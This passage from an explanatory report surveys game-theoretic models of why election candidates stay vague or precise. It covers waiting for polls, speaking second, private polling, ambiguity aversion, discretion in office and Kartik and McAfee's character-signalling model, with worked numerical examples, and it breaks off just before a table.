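An example invented for this report shows when waiting helps a candidate. The median is again −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and for now these are also the only policies a candidate can announce. Each candidate can commit to a policy early or stay silent until a late poll reveals the median. Voters dislike the silence, so they add 0.5 to their loss from a candidate who waited.

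Suppose one candidate commits to 0 and the other waits, then announces whatever the median turns out to be. If the median is −1 or 1, the median voter's loss is 1 from the early candidate and 0.5 from the late one, so the late one wins. If the median is 0, the early candidate wins because the voter's loss from that candidate is zero. The candidate who waits therefore wins with probability two thirds, compared with one half if both commit to 0.

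If both candidates wait, they announce the same policy, face the same charge and each win half of the time. A candidate who committed early while the other waited would win only a third of the time, because an early platform beats a late one only if it matches the median exactly. Both candidates therefore stay silent until the poll arrives. If the charge is above 1, waiting fails, because a candidate who commits early to 0 wins even when the median is −1 or 1.

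The result is less robust if candidates can also announce policies between these three. A commitment to 0.5 is half a unit from both 0 and 1, so a median voter at either point has a squared loss of 0.25. If the charge for waiting is 0.5, this commitment beats waiting whenever the median is 0 or 1, which is two thirds of the time. But a commitment to 0 beats a commitment to 0.5 equally often, and waiting beats a commitment to 0. Every choice loses to some other choice, so candidates would have to be unpredictable.

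| Charge for silence | Only −1, 0 and 1 available | Any policy available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Both wait | Both wait |
| Between 0.25 and 1 | Both wait | No stable choice |
| Above 1 | Both commit to 0 | Both commit to 0 |

For waiting to help, the late poll must also be fairly accurate. Suppose it identifies the true median with probability r and otherwise points to one of the other two positions at random. With three policies, a penalty of 0.5 for waiting and a rival committed to 0, a candidate who waited can't win by announcing 0, because the rival offers the same policy without the penalty. The candidate must choose −1 or 1 even when the poll points to the middle. The candidate wins with probability r when the poll points to one side, which happens two thirds of the time, and with probability (1 − r)/2 when it points to the middle. The overall chance of winning is r/2 + 1/6,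 which exceeds one half only if r is above two thirds. A candidate who waits for a poll that is right 80 percent of the time wins 57 percent of elections, compared with 67 percent if the poll is always right.

Voters may benefit from this kind of silence even though they dislike it. If both candidates commit to 0, the median voter's average loss is two thirds. If both wait for an accurate poll, she gets the policy she wants and loses only 0.5, from her dislike of silence. A rule that forced candidates to be precise from the start would therefore make her worse off, whereas it would help the voters in Callander and Wilson's model.

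Meirowitz (2005), in *Informational Party Primaries and Strategic Ambiguity*, identifies primaries as one place where candidates might learn what voters want. Voters use primaries to choose a party's candidate, but also get an early opportunity to signal their preferences. Candidates who expect this information have a reason to stay ambiguous until the results are in, because anyone who commits to a platform earlier risks facing a better-informed opponent in the general election. Meirowitz calls the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information, the option value of ambiguity. In the three-policy example, this option raises a candidate's chance of beating a rival at 0 from one half to two thirds. Alesina and Holden (2008), in *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections*, also argue that primaries give candidates an extra incentive to be ambiguous.

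Meirowitz's explanation relies on an equilibrium in which primary voters fully reveal their preferences, but real primaries probably reveal less. The people who vote in one party's primary are not a random sample of the general electorate, so a candidate who treated them as one could badly misjudge the median. The theory also requires that staying silent harm a candidate less than announcing a platform early and changing it later. In *Strategic flip-flopping in political competition*, a 2023 model of elections, candidates announce early and then move towards the median once they have learned where it is, despite a penalty for changing position.

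If candidates were vague only because they were waiting to learn what voters want, they would be vaguest before a primary or a major poll and clearer afterwards. They would also take clear positions before election day. Waiting for information therefore doesn't explain candidates like Péter Magyar in Hungary, who are still vague on election day, when learning more about voters can no longer help them win.

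### Waiting for the rival to speak

Candidates may also stay silent because they want to see the other side's platform first. This gives them an advantage whenever every platform loses to some other platform. Suppose a city can afford only one large project and has three equally large groups of voters, who rank the projects as follows:

- Group 1: roads, schools, hospitals
- Group 2: schools, hospitals, roads
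- Group 3: hospitals, roads, schools

In this example, both candidates know what voters want. Groups 1 and 3 prefer roads to schools, groups 1 and 2 prefer schools to hospitals, and groups 2 and 3 prefer hospitals to roads. Whichever project the first candidate promises, the second can win two thirds of the vote by promising the one that two of the groups prefer to it.

In *Optimal Timing of Policy Announcements in Dynamic Election Campaigns*, Kamada and Sugaya (2020) study when candidates clarify their positions if opportunities to do so are limited and arrive at random. They show that, in equilibrium, candidates use ambiguous language for a long time. Their models cover several kinds of election, including those where candidates differ in valence and those with more than one policy dimension.

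A much simpler invented campaign, using the three projects, shows the logic. Each day, each candidate has a 10 percent chance of getting an opportunity to announce a project, perhaps in a televised interview, and they never both get one on the same day. Each can announce only once. Voters prefer a candidate who has named a project to one who hasn't, and choose at random if neither has.

A candidate who speaks with n days left will win only if the rival gets no opportunity on any of those days, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. If the candidate lets the opportunity pass while the rival is also silent, the two are in the same position, so each has an even chance of winning. Speaking is therefore worthwhile only if 0.9ⁿ is above one half, which requires six or fewer days left. Even if the campaign lasted a year, both candidates would stay silent until the final week.

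After that, they take the first opportunity to speak, but they may never get one. A given candidate has a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of still being silent on election day, and there is a 21 percent chance that both are. If opportunities are rarer, candidates are willing to speak earlier. With a daily chance of 2 percent, a candidate would speak with up to 34 days left, but would still have a 49 percent chance of being silent on election day. So this theory can explain why some candidates never become clear, but only by their bad luck in not getting an opportunity.

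Speaking second gives no advantage in the basic model, because a candidate who announces the known median can't lose. It also gives no advantage if two otherwise equal candidates have the same uncertain beliefs about the median, since the first can safely announce the middle of those beliefs. The advantage returns if one candidate is more popular for reasons unrelated to policy.

*Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra, 2024) analyses such a contest. In its model, the median voter's position is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the voter's preferred position. The stronger candidate has higher valence and is also more competent, meaning more likely to carry out the announced policy instead of leaving the status quo in place. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the candidates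 are equally competent and the stronger one has a valence advantage of 0.25.

If the weaker candidate speaks first, the stronger one copies the platform and wins for certain. If the stronger candidate speaks first, the best platform is 0. The weaker candidate's best reply is then to stand half a unit away, at 0.5 for example. The median voter prefers this platform if

(m − 0.5)² < m² − 0.25,

which simplifies to m > 0.5. The weaker candidate therefore wins with a probability of one quarter. Both candidates would like to speak second, but the weaker one has no hope of winning otherwise and is more willing to wait. The stronger candidate expects this and speaks early, because waiting is costly and the other will wait longer.

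In this equilibrium, only the weaker candidate stays silent, and only briefly, because they can reply as soon as the stronger candidate makes an announcement. In the city example, both candidates stay silent for most of the campaign because whoever speaks first is certain to lose if the other gets a chance to reply. In Karp and colleagues' model, the stronger candidate is still the favourite after speaking first. How long candidates stay silent therefore depends heavily on how much damage a reply can do and on whether waiting is itself a disadvantage.

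Whether candidates are vague or unpredictable also depends on timing. If Karp and colleagues' candidates had to announce at the same moment, the stronger would want to match the weaker and the weaker would want to be different, so each would usually have to randomise among precise platforms. Karp and colleagues regard such mixed strategies as an artefact of models that force candidates to move simultaneously. A candidate who can wait doesn't need to guess what the rival will do, and so stays silent briefly and then makes a predictable choice.

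These theories of waiting concern two candidates. *Strategic ambiguity of party positions in multiparty competition* considers the existing explanations of ambiguity plausible for two-party systems but says little is known about whether they apply when several parties compete. With five parties, for example, it isn't obvious which would count as the second mover.

### Precise platforms from private polls

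So far, the candidates have had the same information about voters. In practice, campaigns commission their own polls. Bernhardt and colleagues cite figures showing that 209 of 805 campaigns for the US House of Representatives hired private pollsters in 1990, as did 396 of 856 in 1992. In the model in *Private Polling in Elections*, candidates know that a single poll could be wrong, but they don't hedge. They take precise positions that are more extreme than their own polls suggest.

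Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each candidate's poll shows only "left" or "right". The probability of "right" equals the median's position, so it is 80 percent if the median is at 80. By Bayes' rule, a candidate whose poll shows "right" should think the median equally likely to be above or below 71. If two independent polls both showed "right", that midpoint would be 79.

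The candidate with one such poll announces 79. Suppose that candidates in this position announced 71 instead. There is a two-thirds probability that the rival's poll also reports "right". Both candidates then stand at 71 and each has an even chance of winning. But with two polls reporting "right", the median is probably further right than either candidate's own estimate, and a candidate who moved to 72 would beat a rival at 71 about 63 percent of the time. If the rival's poll had reported "left", the rival would be far away, and moving to 72 would lower the candidate's chance of winning by less than one percentage point. Both candidates therefore have a reason to keep moving right until they reach 79, where the median is equally likely to lie on either side if both polls reported "right".

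By the same reasoning, a candidate whose poll result is "left" announces 21. The two polls differ in one election out of three, and the candidates then stand 58 or 59 points apart. Neither candidate can be sure beforehand where the other will stand, but voters hear two precise platforms. When polls can give more than two results, there may be no equilibrium of this simple form. In the version of this case that Bernhardt and colleagues solve, candidates with extreme results choose at random among precise platforms and moderate their positions towards the centre.

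Chan finds that candidates do not always overshoot. Voters in Chan's model also care about candidates' personal qualities, so a small change in platform wins over only some of them. A candidate's best platform then lies between their estimate of the median and the rival's position. In one example, a candidate estimates the median at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best reply is 52 to a rival at 60 and 56 to a rival at 70. This pull towards the rival makes candidates more moderate than their information suggests, because each expects the other's information to be less extreme on average.

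The effect in the polling example works in the opposite direction. Candidates give extra weight to the possibility that their rival has received similar information, since that is when the contest is closest. Which effect is stronger depends on where the information comes from. If there is only one informative poll and each candidate may or may not see it, their platforms are moderate, because a candidate who has seen the poll would learn nothing more about voters from discovering that the rival has seen it too. If the candidates have separate and equally good polls, their platforms may be moderate or extreme.

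Both papers conclude that candidates who can't locate the median exactly serve voters better if they stand some distance apart, because voters can then choose whichever turns out to be nearer to it. But each candidate cares only about winning, so they stand too close together. More accurate polls improve each platform but also make the two more likely to be the same, which can leave voters worse off. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on campaign spending might help voters by reducing spending on polls.

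Candidates may also have private information about which policy would work best, rather than which policy voters like. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) studies this case and finds that candidates again overreact to their private information when choosing platforms.

Most of these models allow candidates to announce only single policies, so they do not directly show that uncertain candidates prefer clarity. But if voters are risk-averse, the models' equilibria would remain equilibria even if candidates could also announce lotteries over policies. A candidate who could gain by switching to a lottery could gain at least as much by switching to the lottery's average policy, and no such switch is profitable in equilibrium. The results could change if candidates could wait for better information, because they could then choose their platforms after learning more about where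 the median voter is.

### Candidates who fear the worst

In all of these models, candidates can assign probabilities to the median voter's possible positions. Baumann and Svec think this requires more information than candidates are likely to have. In their model, candidates consider several descriptions of the electorate possible but have no idea how likely each one is. They judge each platform by its result under the least favourable description.

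This assumption has some support in psychology. In experiments that Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961, most people preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. Economists, including Bade (2013) in *Ambiguity Aversion in Models of Political Economy*, call this preference ambiguity aversion. "Ambiguity" here refers to unknown odds, not vague platforms.

Suppose the candidates know only that the median lies somewhere between 40 and 55, and one of them announces 42. The other would lose with 43 if the median were near 40, and with 41 if it were near 55. Copying the first candidate guarantees half of the votes, so a candidate who wants to avoid the worst case announces exactly 42. The same reasoning applies to every other platform between 40 and 55. Both candidates choose the same precise position, but the theory doesn't predict which one. Greater uncertainty can therefore widen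 the range of possible positions without making the candidates vaguer. Baumann and Svec suggest that this could explain why parties' positions sometimes shift between elections when public opinion hasn't changed.

Vagueness would not protect these candidates, because risk-averse voters prefer a firm commitment to the average position of a vague platform over the vague platform itself. This holds under every description of the electorate, including the worst one.

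Fear of the worst also weakens the case for waiting. In the example with three policies and a charge of 0.5, a candidate who maximises the probability of winning waits for the poll if the rival commits to 0. A candidate who fears the worst copies the rival instead, because copying guarantees a tie, while waiting loses if the median turns out to be 0. But if the rival waits, the candidate who fears the worst also waits, because any early commitment might miss the median. When both candidates fear the worst, both committing to 0 and both waiting are therefore stable outcomes.

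## Keeping freedom to choose policy later

A candidate who stays silent until a late poll arrives uses the freedom to choose a policy before election day. That freedom may also be valuable after the election, which could explain why some candidates are still vague when people vote. Downs thought that a vague candidate has more room to act in office without losing credibility. Aragonès and Neeman (2000) build a theory on this advantage in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, and their 1996 version gives several reasons for it. Politicians may be unsure what they will want in two years' time, or may value having a choice for its own sake. A winner who has promised little can also offer lobbyists a policy in return for their support. In *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization*, Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson (2024) add that voters are unlikely to think a vague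 promise has been broken, because so many policies are compatible with it.

This freedom is usually called discretion. Politicians may want it for their own purposes, but voters sometimes have reason to grant it.

### Hiding preferences behind noisy policy

*The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1990) studies a party in office that wants to be re-elected but also cares about policy. The party can add random noise to the results of its policies. Voters use those results to guess what the party would do in a second term, when it will face no further election and will follow its own preferences.

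In the 1987 version of the model, a party whose policy is free of noise can't hide anything, so it does what it wants. With some noise, a moderate result makes voters expect a more moderate second term. In one numerical example, they lower their forecast by 0.4 points for each point of moderation they see. The party therefore gives up part of what it wants now for a better chance of re-election. But voters aren't fooled on average. If they know a party has become more eager for office, they allow for this, so its extra moderation wins no extra votes.

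An invented example, which leaves out any moderation in the first term, shows how the party can still gain from noise. Its ideal policy is equally likely to turn out to be 20 or 60, and the rival party's is 0. The median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50, and voters mind every point of distance equally. If voters know that the party wants 20, it wins when the median is above 10, which happens 40 percent of the time. If they know that it wants 60, it wins when the median is above 30, which happens 20 percent of the time. If noise hides its preferences completely, it wins 30 percent of the time in either case.

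The party's overall chance of re-election is 30 percent with or without noise, but with noise it wins more often when defeat would hurt it more. Suppose its loss is the squared distance between policy and its ideal. If the rival wins, that loss is 400 when the party wants 20 and 3,600 when it wants 60. The chance of re-election reduces the party's average loss by 600 if noise hides its preferences, but by only 440 if voters know them. Noise also makes the party miss its own targets, so it will accept noise if those misses add less than the difference, 160, to its average loss.

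A party that cared only about office would gain nothing from noise in this example, and would lose votes if voters disliked risk. Alesina and Cukierman agree with Shepsle that such a party should be as clear as possible. But a party with policy goals may choose noise even when voters are slightly risk-averse. Ambiguity is more tempting if the party can keep voters uncertain without losing control of policy, for instance by saying little about its aims.

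The theory assumes that voters who saw a moderate policy without noise would know whether it came from a moderate party or from an extreme one pretending to be moderate, which is doubtful. If they couldn't tell, an incumbent could mislead them with a clear policy and would have less need for noise. The theory also covers only incumbents, since a challenger has no results to blur.

### Moving apart to be vaguer

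In Aragonès and Neeman's model, candidates want to win and to have as much discretion as possible in office, but they have no policy goals. They first choose an ideology, for example by joining a party, and decide later in the campaign how precise to be. They are unsure where the median voter is.

Suppose voters form left, centre and right blocs, and winning is worth 10 to a candidate with a vague platform but only 6 to one with a precise platform. If both candidates are centrists, the centrist voters decide the election and choose whoever is more precise. If both candidates are vague, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 5. Either could then guarantee victory, and a payoff of 6, by becoming precise. Both therefore end up precise, each with an even chance of winning and an average payoff of only 3.

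One of the candidates now moves to the left. In this version of the model, voters look first at ideology, so the left votes for the leftist and everyone else votes for the centrist, however vague the candidates are. Precision no longer wins votes, so both candidates are vague. If the left has a 35 percent chance of being a majority, the expected payoff is 3.5 for the leftist and 6.5 for the centrist. The leftist will probably lose, but 3.5 is still better than the 3 expected from staying in the centre. If neither the left nor the right has more than a 30 percent chance of a majority, both candidates stay in the centre and are precise.

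Economists had already found the same pattern in a variation on Hotelling's model of shops along a street. If shops compete on price as well as location, neighbours undercut each other, so sellers may prefer to be far apart. Precision is like a low price, because voters like it and candidates would rather not offer it.

In a second version, voters weigh ideology against vagueness. The median is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a winner may choose any policy up to a distance *a* from the announced ideology. Winning is worth *k* + *a*², where *k* is the value of office without any discretion. If *k* is 0.5, the candidates choose ideologies of −0.25 and 1.25, and *a* is 2 for both. Either could raise the chance of winning from 50 to 94 percent by becoming completely precise, but winning would then be worth 0.5 instead of 4.5. If *k* is above about 2.06, both candidates choose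 an ideology of 0.5 and are completely precise.

These platforms are very vague. One allows any policy from −2.25 to 1.75 and the other any policy from −0.75 to 3.25, although the median is certain to be between 0 and 1. The ranges overlap, so two candidates with clearly different ideologies could do the same thing in office. The model assumes that candidates want discretion, so it is better at showing what they will give up for it than at explaining why they want it. Aragonès and Neeman point out that the same mathematics would fit candidates who wanted the freedom to be corrupt.

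### Keeping donors without losing the centre

In Alesina and Holden's model, candidates have a more specific reason to be vague, because donors have extreme views and their money persuades voters in the middle. The candidates care about policy, but neither voters nor donors know exactly which policies the candidates prefer. Each candidate may announce a range of policies and, after winning, choose any of them.

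In one example, policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-wing candidate wants either 0.1 or 0.4, and the right-wing rival stands at 0.75. A left-wing candidate known to want 0.1 would put off too many people in the centre, while one known to want 0.4 would raise too little money. Either kind of candidate can hide which policy they want by announcing the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4, and so has a better chance of winning.

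This result is fragile. Alesina and Holden prove that it fails if the median voter's position follows a uniform distribution, as it does in most of the examples above. In that case, either money or closeness to the centre always matters more, so one kind of candidate gains by being recognised. Their example uses a different distribution, under which each extra dollar helps a campaign more than the one before. They think a similar assumption may be necessary for the result. The assumption is plausible for a campaign that can't yet afford an office or television advertising, but less so for one that already has plenty of both.

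Primaries strengthen the motive, even without donors. Suppose two candidates for the same nomination prefer policies of 0.2 and 0.3 and don't know whom the other party will nominate. If both announce the same range, the winner can decide whether to be more specific after learning who the opponent is. This reason for vagueness disappears if the opponent is known. Candidates for a nomination should therefore be clearer when they expect to face a sitting president than in an open race like 2008, though the need for donations could still keep them vague.

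A long voting record also limits how vague a candidate can be. Alesina and Holden suggest this may be why commentators describe years in the Senate as baggage for a presidential candidate. Newcomers can appeal to a wider range of people, but donors may trust them less.

### When voters benefit from discretion

*Electoral ambiguity and political representation* (Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, 2017) presents a model in which voters have a reason to want some vagueness. The winner learns something relevant to policy after taking office, such as whether the economy is in recession, and a precise promise would prevent the winner from using this information.

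In a simple example, normal times and a recession are equally likely. The median voter wants public spending to grow by 2 percent in normal times and 6 percent in a recession, and her loss is the square of the gap between actual growth and the growth she wants. If a politician promises 4 percent and delivers it, growth will be two points off in either state, so her loss is 4. A politician who shared her aims and promised "2 to 6 percent" would choose 2 percent in normal times and 6 percent in a recession, giving the voter exactly what she wants.

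She prefers the range although she dislikes risk. Shepsle's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its lotteries don't depend on what voters need. If the winner tossed a coin between 2 and 6 percent, policy would be right half the time and four points wrong the other half, for an average loss of 8.

But the politician may have other aims. Suppose the winner always wants spending to grow by *b* points more than the voter does. If the promise is "2 to 6 percent" and *b* is no more than 4, the winner chooses 2 + *b* in normal times and the limit of 6 in a recession. The voter's average loss is *b*²/2, which is less than the loss of 4 from the precise promise if *b* is below about 2.8.

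| Extra growth the politician wants | Loss with no promise | Loss from "2 to 6 percent" | Loss from exactly 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |

With only two states, a promise of "exactly 2 or exactly 6" would be better still for a politician who wants one extra point. In normal times, this politician would like 3 percent but would choose 2 over 6. This promise stops working when conditions can vary by small degrees, because the right policy may then fall between 2 and 6.

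Economists call this a delegation problem, in which someone must decide how much freedom to give an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. In a much older version of the problem, political theorists ask whether a representative should be a delegate who carries out voters' instructions or, as Edmund Burke argued, a trustee who uses his or her own judgement. Kartik and colleagues find that voters usually do best with a mixture of the two.

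Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton's 2015 presentation of the model allows for many states. The best policy for the median voter is a number θ between −1 and 1, which only the winner observes. A right-wing winner wants θ + *b*. Each candidate may announce any set of policies, and the winner must choose from the set they announced.

Suppose every value of θ is equally likely and *b* is between 0 and 1. The voter's favourite platform then has an upper limit, *c*, and no lower limit that matters, since the politician never wants to go too far to the left. The limit affects policy only if θ is above *c* − *b*. In those cases policy is always *c*, so the voter wants *c* to equal the average of θ between *c* − *b* and 1:

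*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, so *c* = 1 − *b*.

If *b* is 0.5, she wants a limit of 0.5. Her average loss is then 0.167, compared with 0.25 if the politician had no limit and 0.333 if the politician had to promise exactly 0. She wants no limit if *b* is 0, a tighter limit as *b* grows, and the precise promise once *b* reaches 1.

A candidate should therefore promise not to go too far in the direction voters expect, and leave the rest open. A summary on the American Journal of Political Science's website (2017) gives three examples. In 2008 Barack Obama guaranteed that no family making less than $250,000 a year would see its taxes rise. In 2012 Mitt Romney said his reform of social security would change nothing for people in or near retirement. In 2015 the British Conservatives promised at least £8 billion more for health. Each promise limits what opponents would accuse the party of wanting to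 do, but gives little detail about what it would do. These are only illustrations, and such promises would also appeal to the people they protect if nobody expected new information.

The theory implies that candidates should be vaguest on issues such as the economy, where circumstances may change a lot relative to the disagreement between candidates and voters. Kamada and Kojima's suggestion about risk-seeking voters points instead to vagueness on moral and religious questions.

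### Why the winner is vaguer than voters would like

Voters don't write the platforms. They can only choose between the two that candidates offer, so how well they do depends on the competition.

Suppose the right-wing candidate has a bias, *b*, of 0.5, and the left-wing rival wants policies 0.6 further to the left than the voter does. The rival's best offer to the voter is a platform with a lower limit of −0.4, which gives her an average loss of 0.216. The right-wing candidate could give her an average loss of only 0.167 by accepting an upper limit of 0.5, but can raise that limit to about 1.06 before she would be better off with the rival. The right-wing candidate therefore wins with a range almost twice as wide as the rival's.

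| Rival's bias | Right-wing candidate's upper limit | Voter's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.216 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.250 |

The right-wing candidate's aims are the same in every row, while the rival's bias changes. When the rival is equally biased, neither candidate has an advantage to exploit, and both offer the voter's favourite platform. When the rival's bias is 0.8, the right-wing candidate can win without accepting any limit. Besides equal bias, Kartik and colleagues find only two situations in which voters get the platform they would have chosen for the winner: when the winner fully shares their aims, and when both candidates are so extreme that they make precise promises.

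Voters would still not benefit from a rule that forced candidates to be precise. Both candidates would then promise exactly 0, giving voters a loss of 0.333, which is larger than the loss in any row of the table. In general, the losing candidate can always promise 0, so the winner must offer the voter something at least as good. Callander and Wilson reached the opposite conclusion about such a rule because winners in their model learn nothing after the election.

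The effect of caring more about winning office also varies between models. In Aragonès and Neeman's model, candidates take precise positions if they care enough about office. In Kartik and colleagues' model, when the candidates' popularity is uncertain and either might win, candidates who care more about office choose platforms closer to the voter's favourite platform, which usually leaves some discretion.

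The example also suggests why winners might often be vague even if vagueness wins no votes. The right-wing candidate is both vaguer and more successful because voters are already closer to that candidate's aims. If the losing candidate copied this strategy by dropping the lower limit, the voter's expected loss from the loser's platform would rise from 0.216 to 0.36. *Does fortune favour the vague in election campaigns?* (2017), by the same three political economists, mentions Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron as politicians who seemed to benefit from vagueness. François Fillon accused Macron of cultivating ambiguity in April 2017, less than three weeks before Macron won the French presidency. On this theory, Macron could have won because he was closer to the median voter, and been vague because he could do so and still win. Experiments like Tomz and Van Houweling's can separate this explanation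 from the claim that vagueness itself wins votes, which comparing winners with losers can't do.

As politicians become more polarised in what they want, the policies they carry out can become more alike, because candidates whose aims are further from the voter's have to accept tighter limits. If both candidates have a bias of 0.5, they will choose policies of 0.25 and −0.25 on average, but if the bias rises to 0.8, the averages are only 0.16 and −0.16.

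All of this relies on two assumptions about promises. The first is that candidates can't make a promise depend on circumstances. If they could, both would promise to do what the median voter wanted in each circumstance, and she would have no reason to give them discretion. Shinzo Abe's promise on the consumption tax shows that simple conditions are possible. But nobody could list every circumstance in advance, and voters would struggle to check the ones that only the government can observe.

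The assumption that winners stay within the range they announced is harder to defend, and a limit protects nobody if they don't. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, study campaigns in which candidates can make statements freely and aren't bound by them. They find that voters may prefer a politician who is known to disagree with them to one whose views are too uncertain. A candidate in such a campaign might gain from admitting an unpopular opinion, because voters would at least know what to expect.

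## How a position signals character: the model of Kartik and McAfee

An unpopular opinion may also win votes by making a candidate look honest. During the 2000 presidential race, George W. Bush's spokespeople often alleged that Al Gore would "say anything to get elected". The charge implies that voters should be suspicious of popular positions, because a politician without convictions would take them too. Kartik and McAfee built a model of elections on this idea. Candidates in the model always announce precise platforms, but they hide their type, meaning whether they announce what they believe or whatever will win.

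### Candidates with and without character

As in the basic model, policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, everybody knows where the median voter stands, and two candidates each commit to a single policy. Kartik and McAfee add that each candidate has character with probability b. A candidate with character announces the policy he or she thinks is right, even if it loses votes. These candidates disagree about which policy is right, and a density f(x) describes how common each opinion x is among them. The other candidates are strategic and choose the platform most likely to win.

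Voters care about both policy and character. A voter with ideal point v values a candidate with platform x at

U(x, v) = u(x, v) + λ P(character | x).

Here u(x, v) is the voter's utility from the policy, the probability is her posterior belief that the candidate has character, and λ measures how much she values character. If b or λ is zero, the model reduces to the basic one.

Voters have a practical reason to value character, because no platform covers everything a winner will do in office. Kartik and McAfee suggest that politicians with character might resist special interests that others give in to, in which case λ is the harm done by a politician who gives in. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn describe another common worry about pandering, that it pulls policy towards the opinions of voters who know less than the politicians do.

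The median voter still decides the election, because all voters place the same value on a given candidate's character. If the median voter is indifferent between two platforms, everyone to her left prefers the one further left and everyone to her right prefers the other, so the election is a tie. If she prefers one of them, a majority agrees with her.

### Why strategic candidates can't all stand at the median

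Suppose the median is 0.5 and all strategic candidates announce exactly that. The opinions of candidates with character are spread along the line, so the chance that any one of them is exactly 0.5 is zero. Voters therefore conclude that a candidate at 0.5 is strategic and that a candidate at 0.51 must have character.

A strategic candidate can exploit this by announcing 0.51. If the median voter's loss is the squared distance, the move increases her policy loss by only 0.0001, and she believes she gains λ in character. The candidate wins unless λ is below 0.0001, and in that case a smaller move would win. The median voter theorem therefore fails however little voters care about character.

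The same argument applies to any other platform where strategic candidates might converge. If voters expected strategic candidates to announce exactly 0.6 with positive probability, they would distrust anyone at 0.6, and a candidate could do better by announcing a position right beside it. Strategic candidates must therefore use a mixed strategy, choosing at random from a range of platforms.

Kartik and McAfee point out that no candidate needs to have character for this to happen, as long as voters believe that some do. The opinions of candidates with character only have to cover some interval around the median, not the whole line.

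### The equilibrium

Strategic candidates will spread out only if all the platforms they use are equally good at winning. Each must therefore give the median voter the same total utility, which Kartik and McAfee call α*. If μ(x) is her utility from policy x and g(x) is the density of strategic candidates at x, then

α* = μ(x) + λ b f(x) / [b f(x) + (1 − b) g(x)].

The fraction is the posterior belief in character, by Bayes' rule. Solving for g gives

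g*(x) = max{0, [b f(x) / (1 − b)] [λ / (α* − μ(x)) − 1]}.

The density is zero at any policy so unpopular that the total would fall short of α* even if voters were certain the candidate had character. The requirement that the probabilities sum to one determines α*. Only one value satisfies it, because a higher α* lowers the density at every platform in use.

At any position that strategic candidates take, voters' posterior belief that a candidate has character is (α* − μ(x))/λ, which rises with distance from the median. A candidate further from the median offers a less popular policy but is more likely to believe in it. These two effects cancel out exactly, so the median voter is indifferent between the positions.

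Kartik and McAfee prove that there is no other equilibrium. A strategic candidate can always copy a strategic opponent's behaviour. The copier would lose every time only if voters thought the copier less likely than the opponent to have character at every platform the opponent uses. For that to happen, the copier's original strategy would have to choose each of those platforms more often than the opponent's does, which is impossible because each candidate's probabilities sum to one. Each candidate therefore has some chance of winning, and won't use a platform that gives a lower chance of winning than another.

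There can be no gaps between the platforms in use, because voters would be certain that a candidate in a gap had character, and this candidate would be closer to the median than one on one side of the gap. For the same reason, the range of platforms must include the median.

The only remaining possibility is a different density over a single range. If such a density were higher than g* at one platform, voters would trust candidates there less, so the constant total utility would be lower than α*. The density would then have to exceed g* at every platform in use and cover a narrower range, since it must still sum to one. But voters are certain about the character of anyone just outside that range. Strategic candidates would move there unless voters were already almost certain just inside the range, which requires the density of strategic candidates to be close to zero near the edge. This contradicts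 the requirement that the density exceed g*, which is positive there.

In this equilibrium, no strategic candidate regrets a platform after seeing the opponent's. The outcome is the same whether the candidates announce their platforms simultaneously or in turn, so neither gains by waiting. Karp and colleagues' objection that mixed strategies are an artefact of simultaneous announcements therefore doesn't apply here.

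### Two worked cases

Suppose that half of candidates have character, that their opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the median is 0.5 and that losses are squared. With d as the distance from the median, the formula becomes

g*(x) = max{0, λ / (α* + d²) − 1}.

If λ is 2/π, or about 0.637, the density integrates to one when α* is 1/4. Strategic candidates then use every platform from 0 to 1 but favour the centre. About 68 percent of them choose platforms between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50 percent of candidates with character. The voter puts the chance that a candidate has character at 39 percent at the median and 79 percent at either end. At the median, she loses nothing on policy and gains 0.39 × 0.637, or 0.25, from the chance that the candidate has character. At either end, she gains 0.5 from character but loses 0.25 on policy, which also leaves 0.25. The total is the same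 at every platform, so any two candidates tie.

If λ is about 0.166, α* falls to about 0.041. Strategic candidates then stay within about 0.35 of the median, and about 95 percent of them take positions between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Distance from the median | Belief in character when λ = 0.637 | Belief in character when λ = 0.166 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 49% |
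| 0.3 | 53% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 100% |

About 29 percent of the candidates with character hold opinions more than 0.35 from the median. Voters are sure these candidates are sincere, but still reject them in favour of anyone within the band. For example, the median voter gains 0.166 from the character of a candidate at 0.9 but loses 0.16 on policy. Her total, about 0.006, is well below the 0.041 she gets from a strategic candidate.

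Although voters value character, having it is a handicap. When λ is 0.166, strategic candidates win 57 percent of their elections and candidates with character win 43 percent. When λ is 0.637, the two kinds do equally well. Kartik and McAfee prove that strategic candidates never do worse, since they can choose any platform that a candidate with character might hold and avoid the hopeless ones.

### How the value and frequency of character matter

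Strategic candidates use a wider range of platforms as λ rises. Under the assumptions above, they cover the whole line once λ reaches about 0.38. As λ grows further, they imitate candidates with character more closely, and in the limit the two kinds choose platforms in the same way.

This makes policy worse for the median voter. As λ rises from 0.166 to 0.637, her average squared loss from a strategic candidate's platform rises from 0.017 to 0.053, while her loss from a candidate with character stays at 0.083. Yet her total utility, α*, rises from 0.041 to 0.25. Kartik and McAfee explain that she now gets more satisfaction from each candidate who has character. But this increase comes from a change in her tastes, so it is not good evidence that elections serve her better. Her utility also rises when character becomes more common, or when the opinions of candidates with character move towards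 the centre, and those increases are more informative.

The effect of b on platforms is less obvious. The next table keeps λ at 0.166.

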